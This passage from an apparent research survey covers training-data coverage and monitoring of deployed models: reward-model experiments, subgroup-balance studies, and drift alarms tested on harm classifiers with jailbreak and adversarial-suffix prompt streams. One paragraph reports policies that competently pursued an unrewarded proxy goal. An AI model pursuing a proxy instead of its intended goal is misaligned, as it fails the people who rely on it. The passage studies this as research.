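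Labelled data allows a more direct check of whether distance in an embedding predicts errors. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* sorts test cases by their distance from the training data, divides them into ten equal-sized bins and calculates the error rate in each. If errors increase with distance, the embedding captures something that affects performance. The paper repeats the analysis for several kinds of shift, such as new projects and later time periods, because a distance that predicts errors under one may not do so under another. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) provides some supporting evidence from a related task, the detection of machine-written text. Detectors trained on one language model's outputs worked better on another's when the two models' outputs overlapped more in an embedding (r = 0.755).

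None of these checks can show that the embedding contains every causal feature. Expert-written pairs test only the features the experts thought of, and the error rates describe only the kinds of message that already have labels. The checks could all miss a dialect in which a common word for tiredness also means chest pain. Finding such a problem requires labelling new messages, including some that look well covered. A small sample can be enough if errors are frequent. If the assistant gives wrong advice on 20% of a group's messages, labelling a random sample of 30 correctly has a 99.9% chance of revealing at least one mistake.

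## Experiments that remove overlap from the training data

Researchers can measure how much overlap matters by removing it. They train the same kind of model on several versions of a dataset, each with fewer examples of some combination of features or some group of people, and then test it on the cases that are now rare. Two experiments on reward models found that performance clearly dropped. In experiments on medical images and online comments, performance did not drop for some groups, even when the fine-tuning data left them out entirely.

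### Reward models trained on correlated features

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar worked with UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and responses that includes scores from 0 to 5 for qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the reward of a response as

r = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following

and labelled the response with the higher reward as the preferred one, choosing at random when the rewards were equal. They then drew four training sets of 15,000 pairs. The sets differed in how strongly a lead in truthfulness went together with a lead in instruction-following, with a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The reward models never received the scores. A small network had to learn the reward from embeddings of the texts, which came from a fixed language model, Meta's Llama-3-8B.

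Each reward model was tested on two sets of new texts. One set had the same correlation as the model's training data. The other contained only *mixed pairs*, in which one response is more truthful and the other follows the instructions better, so its correlation was −0.8.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, mixed pairs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 |
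| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 6.3 |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 |

Accuracy on the first test hardly changed, so the models could handle new texts as long as the features came in familiar combinations. A developer who tested only on data from the same source would have seen a 1.7-point drop and missed the 6.7-point drop on mixed pairs.

Correlation cannot explain the whole gap, because the gap is already 4.8 points at a correlation of zero. Mixed pairs are probably harder even then, since the two differences partly cancel and leave the responses close in reward. The increase in the gap from 4.8 to 9.8 points is a better measure of the damage from correlation.

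The growth has a geometric explanation. Each pair is a point whose horizontal coordinate is the first response's lead in truthfulness, δ₁, and whose vertical coordinate is its lead in instruction-following, δ₂. The first response wins if ¼δ₁ + ¾δ₂ is above zero, so the boundary between winning and losing is a line through the origin with slope −1/3. If a model gives truthfulness a weight of α̂ instead of ¼, its boundary has slope −α̂/(1 − α̂). For any weight between 0 and 1, this boundary runs through the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, which contain the mixed pairs. In the other two quadrants, one response is better on both features, so the model is right with any such weight.

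Only mixed pairs can therefore reveal a wrong weight, and they become rarer as the correlation rises, as the earlier formula shows. Suppose response A is two points more truthful than response B but follows the instructions one point less well. The true reward is a quarter of a point higher for B, but a model that weighted the features equally would prefer A. With normally distributed differences, that model would misjudge about 15% of pairs at a correlation of 0 and less than 4% at 0.9, so training on highly correlated data would do little to correct its weights. With the same weights, it would misjudge 31% of pairs at a correlation of −0.8.

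The third row of the table is the most realistic, because the correlation between the two scores across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63. The labels are less realistic because they follow exactly from a formula with two features, whereas human raters are inconsistent and care about more than two things. The size of the losses may be different with real preference data, but the geometric argument applies whenever a model has to learn how people trade one quality off against another.

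Policies that act in simulated worlds can fail in a similar way. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained policies on mixtures of game levels, some where the true goal and a simpler proxy goal require the same behaviour and some where they require different behaviour. In two of the games, which involve finding cheese, every training method did well on levels where the goals agree, whatever the mixture. When policies scored badly on the other levels, it was mostly because they competently pursued the proxy, which the researchers had never rewarded.

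### When raters' aims determine their prompts

The second experiment tests the earlier example, in which raters care about either helpfulness or harmlessness and so write different types of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has one part for each aim. In 2024, Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for the two missing combinations of prompt type and aim, such as labels for which response is more helpful when the prompt is meant to provoke a harmful answer.

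With these labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could vary how often the rater's aim matched the type of prompt. They built six training sets of 30,000 examples, in which the share of matches ranged from 50%, where aim and prompt type are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original data. They trained three kinds of model on each, all of which knew the rater's aim but not the type of prompt:

- The *base* model feeds the text embedding and the rater's aim into a single network, which outputs the reward.
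- The *multihead* model first turns the embedding into a shared representation without using the aim. Two separate output networks then calculate the reward, one for each aim.
- The *adversarial* model adds a third network to the multihead design, which tries to guess the rater's aim from the shared representation. Training adjusts the representation to make the guess fail, so that it drops information about the type of prompt but keeps what affects the reward.

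The table gives accuracy on new examples in which aim and prompt type did not match.

| Matches in training | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When the training data contained only matches, all three models fell to just below 55%, not far above guessing. The two more elaborate designs did slightly worse than the base model, although they were about four points better on matched examples. Their better architecture did not make up for the judgements missing from the data.

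When 20% of the training examples were mismatched, the adversarial model gained 7.8 points, over three-quarters of its gain from fully random prompts, while the base model achieved only about a third of its possible gain. The adversarial model's accuracy on matched examples fell only slightly, from 68.4% to 67.9%.

The mismatched labels were all synthetic, in both training and testing, so some of the improvement could come from learning the synthetic labeller's habits rather than what people with that aim would prefer. The models were also given each rater's aim, which developers seldom know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters to explain their choices. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) develops that idea for simulated robot tasks. It uses the stated reasons to separate the features that matter from those that merely accompany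 them, and also covers the case where only a quarter or half of the choices come with a reason.

### Groups that can be left out

Both experiments removed combinations of features. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) removed groups instead, with much more mixed results. They trained models to recognise fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, malignant skin lesions in photographs and toxic comments in online discussions. They also used a simpler task with coloured handwritten digits.

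The researchers first trained the models on each task using a random sample of the data. For each attribute, such as sex or the angle of the X-ray, they divided the remaining data into two groups and built 11 fine-tuning sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. They fitted a line to each group's accuracy to measure how much the group gained from a larger share.

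The X-ray model was about equally accurate on older patients whether its fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. The skin-lesion model was almost 10 points less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data contained none of them. The table lists the change in accuracy that the fitted lines imply when a group's share of the fine-tuning data rises from 0 to 100% and the whole network is fine-tuned. Each figure is an average over the attribute's two groups.

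| Task | Attribute | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the image | 12.9 |
| Toxic comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 5.8 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 3.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Over or under 60 | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white | −0.3 |

Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations for such differences. A group might gain more from extra data if it was rare in the initial training sample, if the initial model did badly on it, or if it had unequal numbers of positive and negative cases. None explained the differences consistently. For example, X-rays showing medical devices made up only about a fifth of the data, yet the model's loss on them did not fall as their share rose.

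The evidence against these explanations is weaker for the toxic comments, where sensitivity correlated strongly with the initial model's accuracy on a group (0.93) and with class imbalance (−0.95). Initial accuracy also correlated moderately with sensitivity in the X-ray data (0.52). These explanations fail as general rules, but they may still be right for a particular dataset.

Newer studies have also found that leaving out a group only sometimes does harm. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) trained face detectors on photographs, leaving out one ethnic group at a time and keeping the number of images constant. Detectors trained without Asian faces still found 92% of them, slightly more than detectors trained without another group did. Leaving out Indian faces did not visibly harm detection of Indian faces either. However, detectors trained without Black faces found 83.5%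 of them, compared with about 86% when another group was left out. These figures are averages of three runs, and one person annotated the whole dataset by perceived ethnicity, so small differences may not be reliable.

*An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation* examined models that outline the prostate in MRI scans. It compared 32 matched pairs of Black and White patients and found a significant difference in accuracy only when the training data contained no Black patients. That difference had a p-value of 0.03, which is weak evidence because the study made several such comparisons. The models were most accurate for both races when the training data contained equal numbers of each.

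*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) trained a language model to predict how offensive people from different backgrounds find a text. The researchers held out one group for each attribute, including raters from Brazil and raters over 50. The model did better on the held-out groups when they scored its predictions for individuals and groups, but worse when they scored its predictions for the whole population. Whether leaving out a group does harm can therefore depend on how performance is measured.

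### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's sensitivity depends on how the initial model represents it. Under their *latent separation hypothesis*, a group needs its own training examples if the model's internal representations of that group are separate from those of other groups. If the representations are mixed together, the model can learn what it needs for one group from examples of the other.

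They measure separation by the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. They compare cases with the same correct label, such as healthy men and healthy women. Otherwise, two groups might look separate only because one has more disease.

A theorem supports part of the hypothesis. Take two classifiers that use the same fixed representation but learned from data with different shares of each group. If the groups' representations are at most ε apart for each label, then for either group

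change in the group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy.

The reason is that a classifier gives the right answer for a given label in some region of the representation space, and the share of a group's cases that fall in that region differs from the share for the whole population by at most ε. Each classifier's accuracy on the group is therefore within ε of its overall accuracy, so between two classifiers, the change in the group's accuracy is within 2ε of the change in overall accuracy. For example, if ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy changes by one point, the group's accuracy can change by at most 11 points.

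The theorem applies to *last-layer fine-tuning*, in which developers retrain only the final layer, which maps the representation to an answer. It also holds if they retrain several layers on top of a fixed representation, but not if the representation changes. A large separation permits a large change in accuracy but does not guarantee one.

Another limitation is that the researchers measured separation by calculating the distance for each dimension of the representation and taking the average. The theorem requires the distance between the full distributions, which can be much larger. In the earlier example of 400 independent features that each differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, the average distance would be 0.08, but the full distance would be 0.95. The measured values can still rank attributes by separation, but they do not give a reliable limit on the change in accuracy. For the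 skin images, even random splits of the data had a distance above 0.25, probably because the sample was small, so the theorem's limit was more than 50 points, which is too loose to be useful.

The hypothesis therefore depends mostly on the experiments. The cleanest comparison comes from classifying handwritten digits as odd or even, because the groups were equally common and equally easy for the initial model. Red and green digits had similar representations, and leaving one colour out of the training data hardly affected accuracy. The representations of digits above and below five were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits, and accuracy on either group fell sharply when its share of the training data approached zero.

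On the three real tasks, attributes with greater separation also tended to be more sensitive. The "absent" groups had still appeared in the initial training sample, so the team also trained models in a single round without that earlier exposure. This made the effects much larger, and the most separated groups again lost the most. With full fine-tuning or a single round of training, the correlation between separation and sensitivity ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. Some of these correlations come from only about five attributes, so their exact size means little.

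The pattern also appeared in two large radiology models that other teams had trained on over a million images, with correlations from 0.60 to 0.95. Balancing the fine-tuning data by the type or angle of X-ray raised accuracy by about three points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

To test whether separation causes sensitivity, Alloula and colleagues trained an X-ray model with a penalty for keeping groups apart. Separation fell by 13%, and the average effect of a group's share on its accuracy fell from one point to zero. But the effect was small to begin with, and the model's overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

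### Missing groups and missing combinations

The two sets of results are compatible, because training data can lack a group without lacking any combination of causal features. In the UltraFeedback experiment, only the rare pairs showed how the two qualities trade off, so no other examples could replace them. In the X-ray experiment, fluid around the lungs presumably looks much the same in men and women, so latent overlap can hold even if one sex is absent, because the other supplies the same causal features. A missing group matters when it has combinations of features that the model represents separately.

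Leaving every message from group B out of the medical-advice assistant's training data would do no harm if group A sent enough messages of each kind. The problem is the shortage of urgent, colloquial messages, which also affects the few people in group A who write that way. Collecting more messages from group B would help only if enough of them were urgent and colloquial.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, provide stronger evidence that the representation plays a causal role. They trained 278 small language models on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in the random seed, which set their starting values and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines connecting four cities. In each fine-tuning example,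 the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test examples mixed cities from both regions.

Although the models had nearly the same loss after the initial training, their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Most models, including many that failed on mixed questions, did well on new questions of the familiar kind, with a median accuracy of 89%. The same gap in the fine-tuning data therefore harmed some models much more than others. A developer who retrains a model on the same data cannot assume the new version will handle missing combinations as well as the old one did.

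Yang and Park then changed the representations directly. Giving a model the true coordinates of each city raised its accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates did not help. They also trained models whose initial data never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. None of these models exceeded 20% on mixed questions, and supplying the missing relations afterwards did not solve the problem. Training such a model to imitate the internal representation of one that had seen both regions together did help, but training it to imitate the other model's answers had almost no effect.

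Part of this result also held for Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text. The model had to combine two facts it had learned separately about the same person, and copying a better representation raised its accuracy from 22% to 40%. Most of the evidence, however, comes from an artificial world. The researchers found no measurement that reliably predicted which models would generalise. Their best predictor put only 7 of the 15 most successful models in its top tenth.

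A model may need to see only a few combinations of features in training if its representation has the right structure. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that two combinations per feature value are enough to generalize to all the others when the representation is *linearly factored*, meaning that each feature contributes its own vector and the vectors add up. With ten topics and ten writing styles, 20 well-chosen combinations out of 100 could be enough. The paper found some of this structure in large pretrained vision models, but not perfect factoring. Architecture can also help. Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 vision models and reported that networks built to treat each attribute independently of the others improved accuracy by 23% over standard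 designs.

Measuring the separation between groups in a different model's embedding can be misleading. Moussi and colleagues found that all four ethnic groups formed clusters in the embedding of a face-recognition model, but only one group lost accuracy when it was left out of the face detector's training data. Recognising a person requires details that finding a face does not. The separation that matters is in the monitored model, and measuring it requires correctly labelled examples from both groups, so a team can't do this as soon as new messages arrive.

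Low separation limits how much a group's accuracy depends on its share of the data, but that accuracy may be poor at every share. In the penalty experiment, the model became less sensitive to the mix of groups and also less accurate.

The best mix of groups can change with the amount of data. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a specialised X-ray model to recognise enlarged hearts, training it on younger patients, older patients or both. With 100 positive examples, training on either age group alone gave better results on a test set of all ages than training on the mixture. With 300, the mixture gave better results than younger patients alone, and with 500 neither group alone had a significant advantage over the mixture. The statistics do not account for variation between training runs, so some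 of these reversals could be due to chance. Even so, the reversals make it risky to apply a result from a small pilot to a much larger training set.

Most of these experiments also divide people into a few broad groups, often just two, which can miss the feature that matters. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex than the other. Balancing the training data by sex did not help. Later work showed that the model relied on chest drains and ECG wires to recognise disease, and that men and women had these at different rates. Once researchers balanced the test data for drains and wires, the accuracy gap disappeared.

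## Experiments that test whether the alarms work

A good monitor raises an alarm soon after a shift and rarely at other times. Nobody knows exactly when a shift began in live traffic, so researchers build artificial streams of data. They start with familiar inputs, switch to different ones at a chosen point and count how many of the new inputs arrive before the alarm.

### Four classifiers and five kinds of shift

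Leong ran 800 such tests on four classifiers that screen prompts for harm. Two of them, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small models with the same architecture but different earlier training. The other two, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, are about a hundred times larger. Every stream started with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of one of five kinds:

- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had reworded
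- prompts in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore
- harmful passages placed inside long, harmless texts
- *jailbreaks* from public collections, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules
- harmful prompts with an *adversarial suffix*, a string of text that an algorithm has optimised to mislead a classifier

With 20 random seeds and two window sizes, there were 4 × 5 × 20 × 2 = 800 runs. The monitor compared the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with its first 100 or 200, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the thresholds described earlier. It did not use the prompts themselves. Each run also had a control stream of 500 harmless prompts. A run counted as a validated detection only if the first alarm came after the switch and the control stream produced no alarm.

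By this standard, the monitor succeeded in 694 of the 800 runs, or 86.8%. It missed no shifts, since every stream eventually set off an alarm. The 106 failures were all false alarms, either before the switch or on the control stream. With a window of 100, the average delay in the validated runs was 39.7 prompts, so the alarm typically came when less than half of the window was new. With a window of 200, the average delay was 45.6 prompts.

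The delay depended heavily on the classifier and the kind of shift. The table shows the number of prompts before the alarm, averaged over both window sizes.

| Kind of shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
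| Suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

Suffixes were the slowest shift to detect with DeBERTa and the fastest with Llama Guard, so a team that measured the detection delay on one classifier could badly misjudge it on another.

Llama Guard took longest to set off the alarm on Singlish. Leong suggests, but did not test, that its scores hardly respond to surface changes in the text. The delay could also mean that Llama Guard gave many harmful Singlish prompts the same low scores as harmless ones. The reference prompts were harmless and the new ones mostly harmful, so a classifier that recognised the harm would give much higher scores after the switch and quickly set off the alarm. If Llama Guard missed the harm, the alarm would be slowest where the classifier works worst.

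The main flaw in the design, which Leong acknowledges, is that the correct answer changed together with the wording, so even a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm. The experiment shows that the monitor detects a large change in scores, but not that it detects falling accuracy or a gap in the training data.

Some of the test prompts were also defective. In the samples Leong checked by hand, 14–20% of the reworded prompts and 20–30% of the Singlish ones were refusals by the model that was supposed to write them. The software cut every text off after 1,000 characters, so the classifiers received only harmless filler from 200 of the 300 long texts.

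The paper's current version lists 19 corrections to the previous one, including fixes for two errors in the detectors' code. Leong, the only author, reran all 800 tests with the corrected code, and the rate of validated detections rose only from 86.6% to 86.8%. The main result therefore seems numerically stable, but nobody else has replicated it.

### Varied harmless traffic and partial shifts

The false alarm rate on the control streams ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. These rates may be too low, because the control prompts were also among those used to set the thresholds. The control prompts also came from a single dataset, whereas real users send many kinds of harmless prompt.

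To imitate real traffic, Leong mixed 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including ordinary assistant conversations, programming questions and creative writing. DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after Leong recalibrated the threshold on the mixture. Creative writing caused most of the false alarms. DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative prompts as harmful. Leong removed those before the test, but the scores of the rest still looked unusual. Live traffic has no such filter, so its false alarm rate could be higher. Leong ran this test only on DeBERTa.

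A complete switch from one kind of prompt to another is also easy to detect. In another test on DeBERTa, the share of reworded prompts rose over 50 prompts to a fixed level and stayed there. When that level was 30%, the monitor detected every shift. At 20% it detected 67–87% of shifts, depending on how Leong set the threshold, and at 15% only 33–57%.

These numbers are a reason to monitor groups separately. Suppose one group sends 15% of all messages and its members all start to write differently. A monitor of the total traffic could easily miss the change because only 15% of the messages would be affected, whereas every message in that group's own traffic would be. At DeBERTa's average delay of 28 prompts for rewording, a monitor of that group alone would raise an alarm after about 190 messages of total traffic, if it had enough earlier messages from the group for a reference window.

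Methods that accumulate evidence can detect smaller shifts. In a simulation where 4% of prompts changed, CUSUM detected the shift after about 930 prompts. When 12% changed, CUSUM took 88 prompts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor detected 55% of those shifts and took 1,421 prompts on average. But the simulation used artificial scores and started CUSUM exactly when the shift began. On mixed harmless traffic, CUSUM's false alarm rate was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment, and Leong has not explained the difference.

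Leong also tried a *conformal martingale*, a betting test in which the gambler bets on how each new score ranks among the reference scores. It kept false alarms at or below 1% for all four classifiers without a separate threshold for each, but it was much less sensitive for the two large models. On simulated scores with a 20% shift, it detected 13% of Llama Guard's shifts, compared with 97% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor.

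Prinster and colleagues (2025) developed a weighted version of this test, WATCH, that can detect changes and adapt to covariate shift at the same time. Such methods usually take their weights from estimated density ratios, so another of Leong's findings is relevant to them.

### A failed density ratio that looks healthy

After an alarm, Leong's system tried to correct the classifiers' prediction sets, each of which contains "harmless", "harmful", both or neither. It aimed for 90% prediction-set coverage. The system trained a second classifier, the *domain classifier*, to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings. It then turned the domain classifier's odds into density ratios, clipped them to between 0.1 and 10, and used them to reweight 300 old prompts with known labels.

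For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the domain classifier separated the two samples perfectly. It gave every old prompt almost no chance of being new, so every density ratio fell below 0.1 and every weight ended up at the floor. The effective sample size (ESS) was therefore

(300 × 0.1)² / (300 × 0.1²) = 300,

the highest possible value. The same thing happened with all three kinds of shift that Leong tried, namely rewording, jailbreaks and suffixes. An alarm set to go off when the ESS dropped below 100 would have stayed silent, although the samples were so far apart that the estimate had broken down.

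Equal weights also meant that the correction did almost nothing. After the switch to reworded prompts, 17.5% of Llama Guard's sets contained the right answer, and reweighting raised this to 19%. Gains this small are partly an artefact, because each old prompt had a weight of 0.1 but the system fixed the new prompt's weight at 1. This moved the cut-off for the sets from the 90.3% point of the old scores to the 93% point.

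DeBERTa was the exception. Its ESS was lowest on reworded prompts, at 46, yet reweighting worked best there, raising coverage from 39.5% to 78.5%.

Leong then compressed the embeddings with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data varies most. Llama Guard's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions and ShieldGemma's have 3,584. With 32 dimensions, the domain classifier could no longer separate the samples perfectly. On jailbreaks, Llama Guard's ESS fell from 300 to 19.6 and its coverage rose from 0.555 to 0.885. ShieldGemma's ESS fell to 85 and its coverage rose from 0.690 to 0.895. ShieldGemma's estimate collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and both models' estimates collapsed with 128. The right number of dimensions therefore has to be found separately for each model.

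To test whether the collapse could happen without a shift, Leong randomly split harmless prompts into groups of 300 and 200. With Text-Moderation's embeddings, the domain classifier sorted 94% of the prompts correctly, but on prompts left out of its training its AUC was 0.53, about the same as guessing. It had memorised the split, which is easy with 768 numbers for each of only 500 prompts. Nearly a third of the weights were at the floor, and the ESS was 147.

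DeBERTa's embeddings also have 768 dimensions, but they produced an ESS of about 289 and no weights at the floor, so dimension alone does not explain the collapse. Leong did not run this control on Llama Guard or ShieldGemma. For those two, the only evidence that high dimension caused the collapse is that it disappeared at 32 dimensions and returned at higher ones.

Two precautions described earlier would help. Scoring each prompt with a domain classifier that was not trained on it exposes memorisation. Checking the average weight catches the collapse whatever its cause, because the average should be about 1 and here it was 0.1.

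The improvement in coverage is weaker evidence than the collapse. The 300 old prompts were all harmless and the new ones all counted as harmful, so this was not a pure covariate shift, the only kind that density ratios are meant to correct. Some of the gain may also have come from sets that contain both labels, which are always right but uninformative, because Leong did not measure the size of the sets. The system also left out the scaling factor for samples of unequal size. According to Leong, the ESS finding does not depend on any of these choices.

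### Comparisons of monitoring tools

Most teams would use existing software instead of writing their own monitor. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested the free packages Alibi-Detect, NannyML and PyTorch-OOD. They trained image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others, using only scene types that the collections shared. The shift lowered accuracy by at least 4.6 points, and one classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%.

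Alibi-Detect and NannyML compared windows of 16, 32 or 64 images with the original data, and larger windows generally detected the shift more often. In the hardest case for the classifiers, Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test worked best with small windows. This test adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative distributions instead of taking the largest gap. NannyML's Hellinger distance detected few shifts until the windows were larger. The same Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML.

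These results are not enough to choose a package, because the score for window tests was the share of shifted windows they flagged. A test that flagged every window, shifted or not, would score 100%. A team would also need to know how often each test flags ordinary windows from the team's own traffic.

PyTorch-OOD checks one image at a time, usually in less than a millisecond, but it was much less reliable. Its best method had an AUC of 0.773 on the same shift. With the threshold set for a 95% true positive rate, every method had a false positive rate of at least 83%.

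*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2023) describes a detector that tests a whole window of inputs at once, using only the model's confidence. The detector sets ten confidence thresholds on normal data and calculates the minimum share of normal inputs that should exceed each one. If the minimum for some threshold is 80% but only 60% of the inputs in a new window exceed it, the window is 20 percentage points short. The detector raises an alarm if the average shortfall across the thresholds is statistically significant.

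In tests on ImageNet photographs, this detector was more sensitive overall than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and MMD. It was also about 100,000 times faster, because it does not need the original data after setting the thresholds. However, a model can be just as confident on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones, and the detector then finds no shortfall.

Comparisons like these can easily be unfair if one test has more reference data than the other. An earlier version of Leong's paper reported that a betting test was better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor at detecting partial shifts. At a 30% shift, the betting test detected 10 of 10 and the monitor 4 of 10, but the betting test had 500 reference scores and the monitor only 100. Leong withdrew the claim because, when both had 500, the monitor also detected all ten, with an average delay of 72 prompts compared with 123 for the betting test.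 A team with a weak monitor may benefit more from collecting a larger reference sample than from switching to another test.

### Unusual inputs are not the same as errors

All these monitors look for inputs or scores that differ from earlier ones, but teams want to prevent wrong answers. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how much this mismatch matters by simulating a perfect detector of unusual inputs. They knew where each image came from, so the detector could reject every image from outside the familiar data and accept all others. They tried it on 27 datasets with two neural networks each.

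On images of objects that the networks had no category for, a perfect detector of unusual images typically missed more than 7% of the errors, because the networks also misclassified some familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unusual images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated. It also rejected many correct answers. In one example, brightening the images reduced a network's accuracy by about 13%, but more than 80% of its answers were still right. When the researchers compared six real monitors, the ranking depended on whether the goal was to find unusual images or to find errors.

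Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, found the same mismatch in a simple control task, where a small neural network had to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. They changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of these settings, the pole stayed up even though the system moved in ways that would have been very unlikely in training. An alarm for unusual inputs would therefore have interrupted a working controller.

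The medical-advice assistant shows how much the strength of this objection depends on the users. Suppose it gives wrong advice on 20% of urgent, colloquial messages and 4% of all others. A perfect detector of urgent, colloquial messages would catch 66% of the errors for group B but only 9% for group A, which rarely writes that way. In both groups, the assistant would have answered 80% of the flagged messages correctly.

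One reply is that a coverage monitor only needs to help developers choose which unfamiliar inputs to label first. Developers can measure the error rate on familiar inputs before launch because they have labelled examples of them, but they can't do this for inputs they have hardly seen. This justifies using the alarm to guide labelling, but not to reject every flagged message, which would make the assistant withhold four correct answers for each wrong one.

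Guérin and colleagues propose keeping the same methods but judging them by how many of the model's errors they find. They also recommend removing the training examples that the model gets wrong before fitting a monitor, since those examples don't represent safe inputs well. In their tests, one simple monitor then caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision.

Lin and colleagues go further and predict the harmful outcome itself. For a car, the monitor forecasts the route and raises an alarm if the forecast comes too close to an obstacle. Its margin of error adapts through a simple rule:

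δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ).

Here δ is the share of forecasts allowed to fall outside the margin, eₜ is 1 if the latest forecast was such a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers the working value δₜ, which widens the next margin. In the long run, the share of misses approaches δ however the data shifts. In tests with simulated cars, the monitor detected a high share of collisions in time.

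The rule depends on learning the outcome quickly. A car's monitor can measure within moments where the car went, but the assistant's developers may wait months to learn whether a patient needed emergency care. The method also assumes perfect knowledge of the map and the obstacles.

The monitor in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* doesn't have to wait for labels because it measures disagreement among plausible versions of the model. But it can miss errors that all the versions make. For example, if they all mistake emergencies described in slang for routine complaints, they will agree on the wrong advice and the monitor won't raise an alarm.

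### Alarms that use a few labels

A monitor with only a few true labels can determine whether a shift is harmful, though it takes time. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on a small language model that answered exam-style questions. At each step, the monitor received one question with a true label and 15 labelled by another model. At step 200, the researchers switched to harder questions. The average error rate since launch crossed the permitted limit at step 280, and the monitor raised the alarm at about step 500. A monitor that used only the true labels raised it at about step 530.

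The monitor therefore processed about 3,500 questions between the crossing and the alarm. Leong's monitor needed only about 40 prompts, but all of those had changed at once, and it only had to detect a change in scores. Proving that an average error rate is too high takes far more evidence. The alarm came somewhat earlier with a better labelling model, at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a much smaller model.

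In a second test, the researchers gradually added noise to photographs. The error rate crossed the limit at step 600, and their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760. A method that used no true labels never raised an alarm during the test. All the monitors in these tests allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a team that wanted a lower chance would have to wait longer for an alarm.

In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) tested how much the response to an alarm matters. Their system monitors changes in the embeddings, in the model's uncertainty and in how well its confidence matches its accuracy. It also requests labels for a small random sample of recent inputs and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound exceeds 20%, the system stops answering some inputs and passes them to people, then returns to an older version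 of the model or retrains it.

The researchers compared this system with one that received the same signals but only raised alarms. They used tissue images from several hospitals, pictures in different styles such as sketches and paintings, and everyday photographs with artificial shifts.

| Data | Response | Safety violations | Recovery time | Lowest accuracy in any group | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
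| Tissue images | Alarm only | 46 | 210 | 71% | 3.2 |
| Tissue images | Full system | 0 | 62 | 81% | 24.6 |
| Picture styles | Alarm only | 63 | 260 | 49% | 4.1 |
| Picture styles | Full system | 1 | 88 | 61% | 29.8 |
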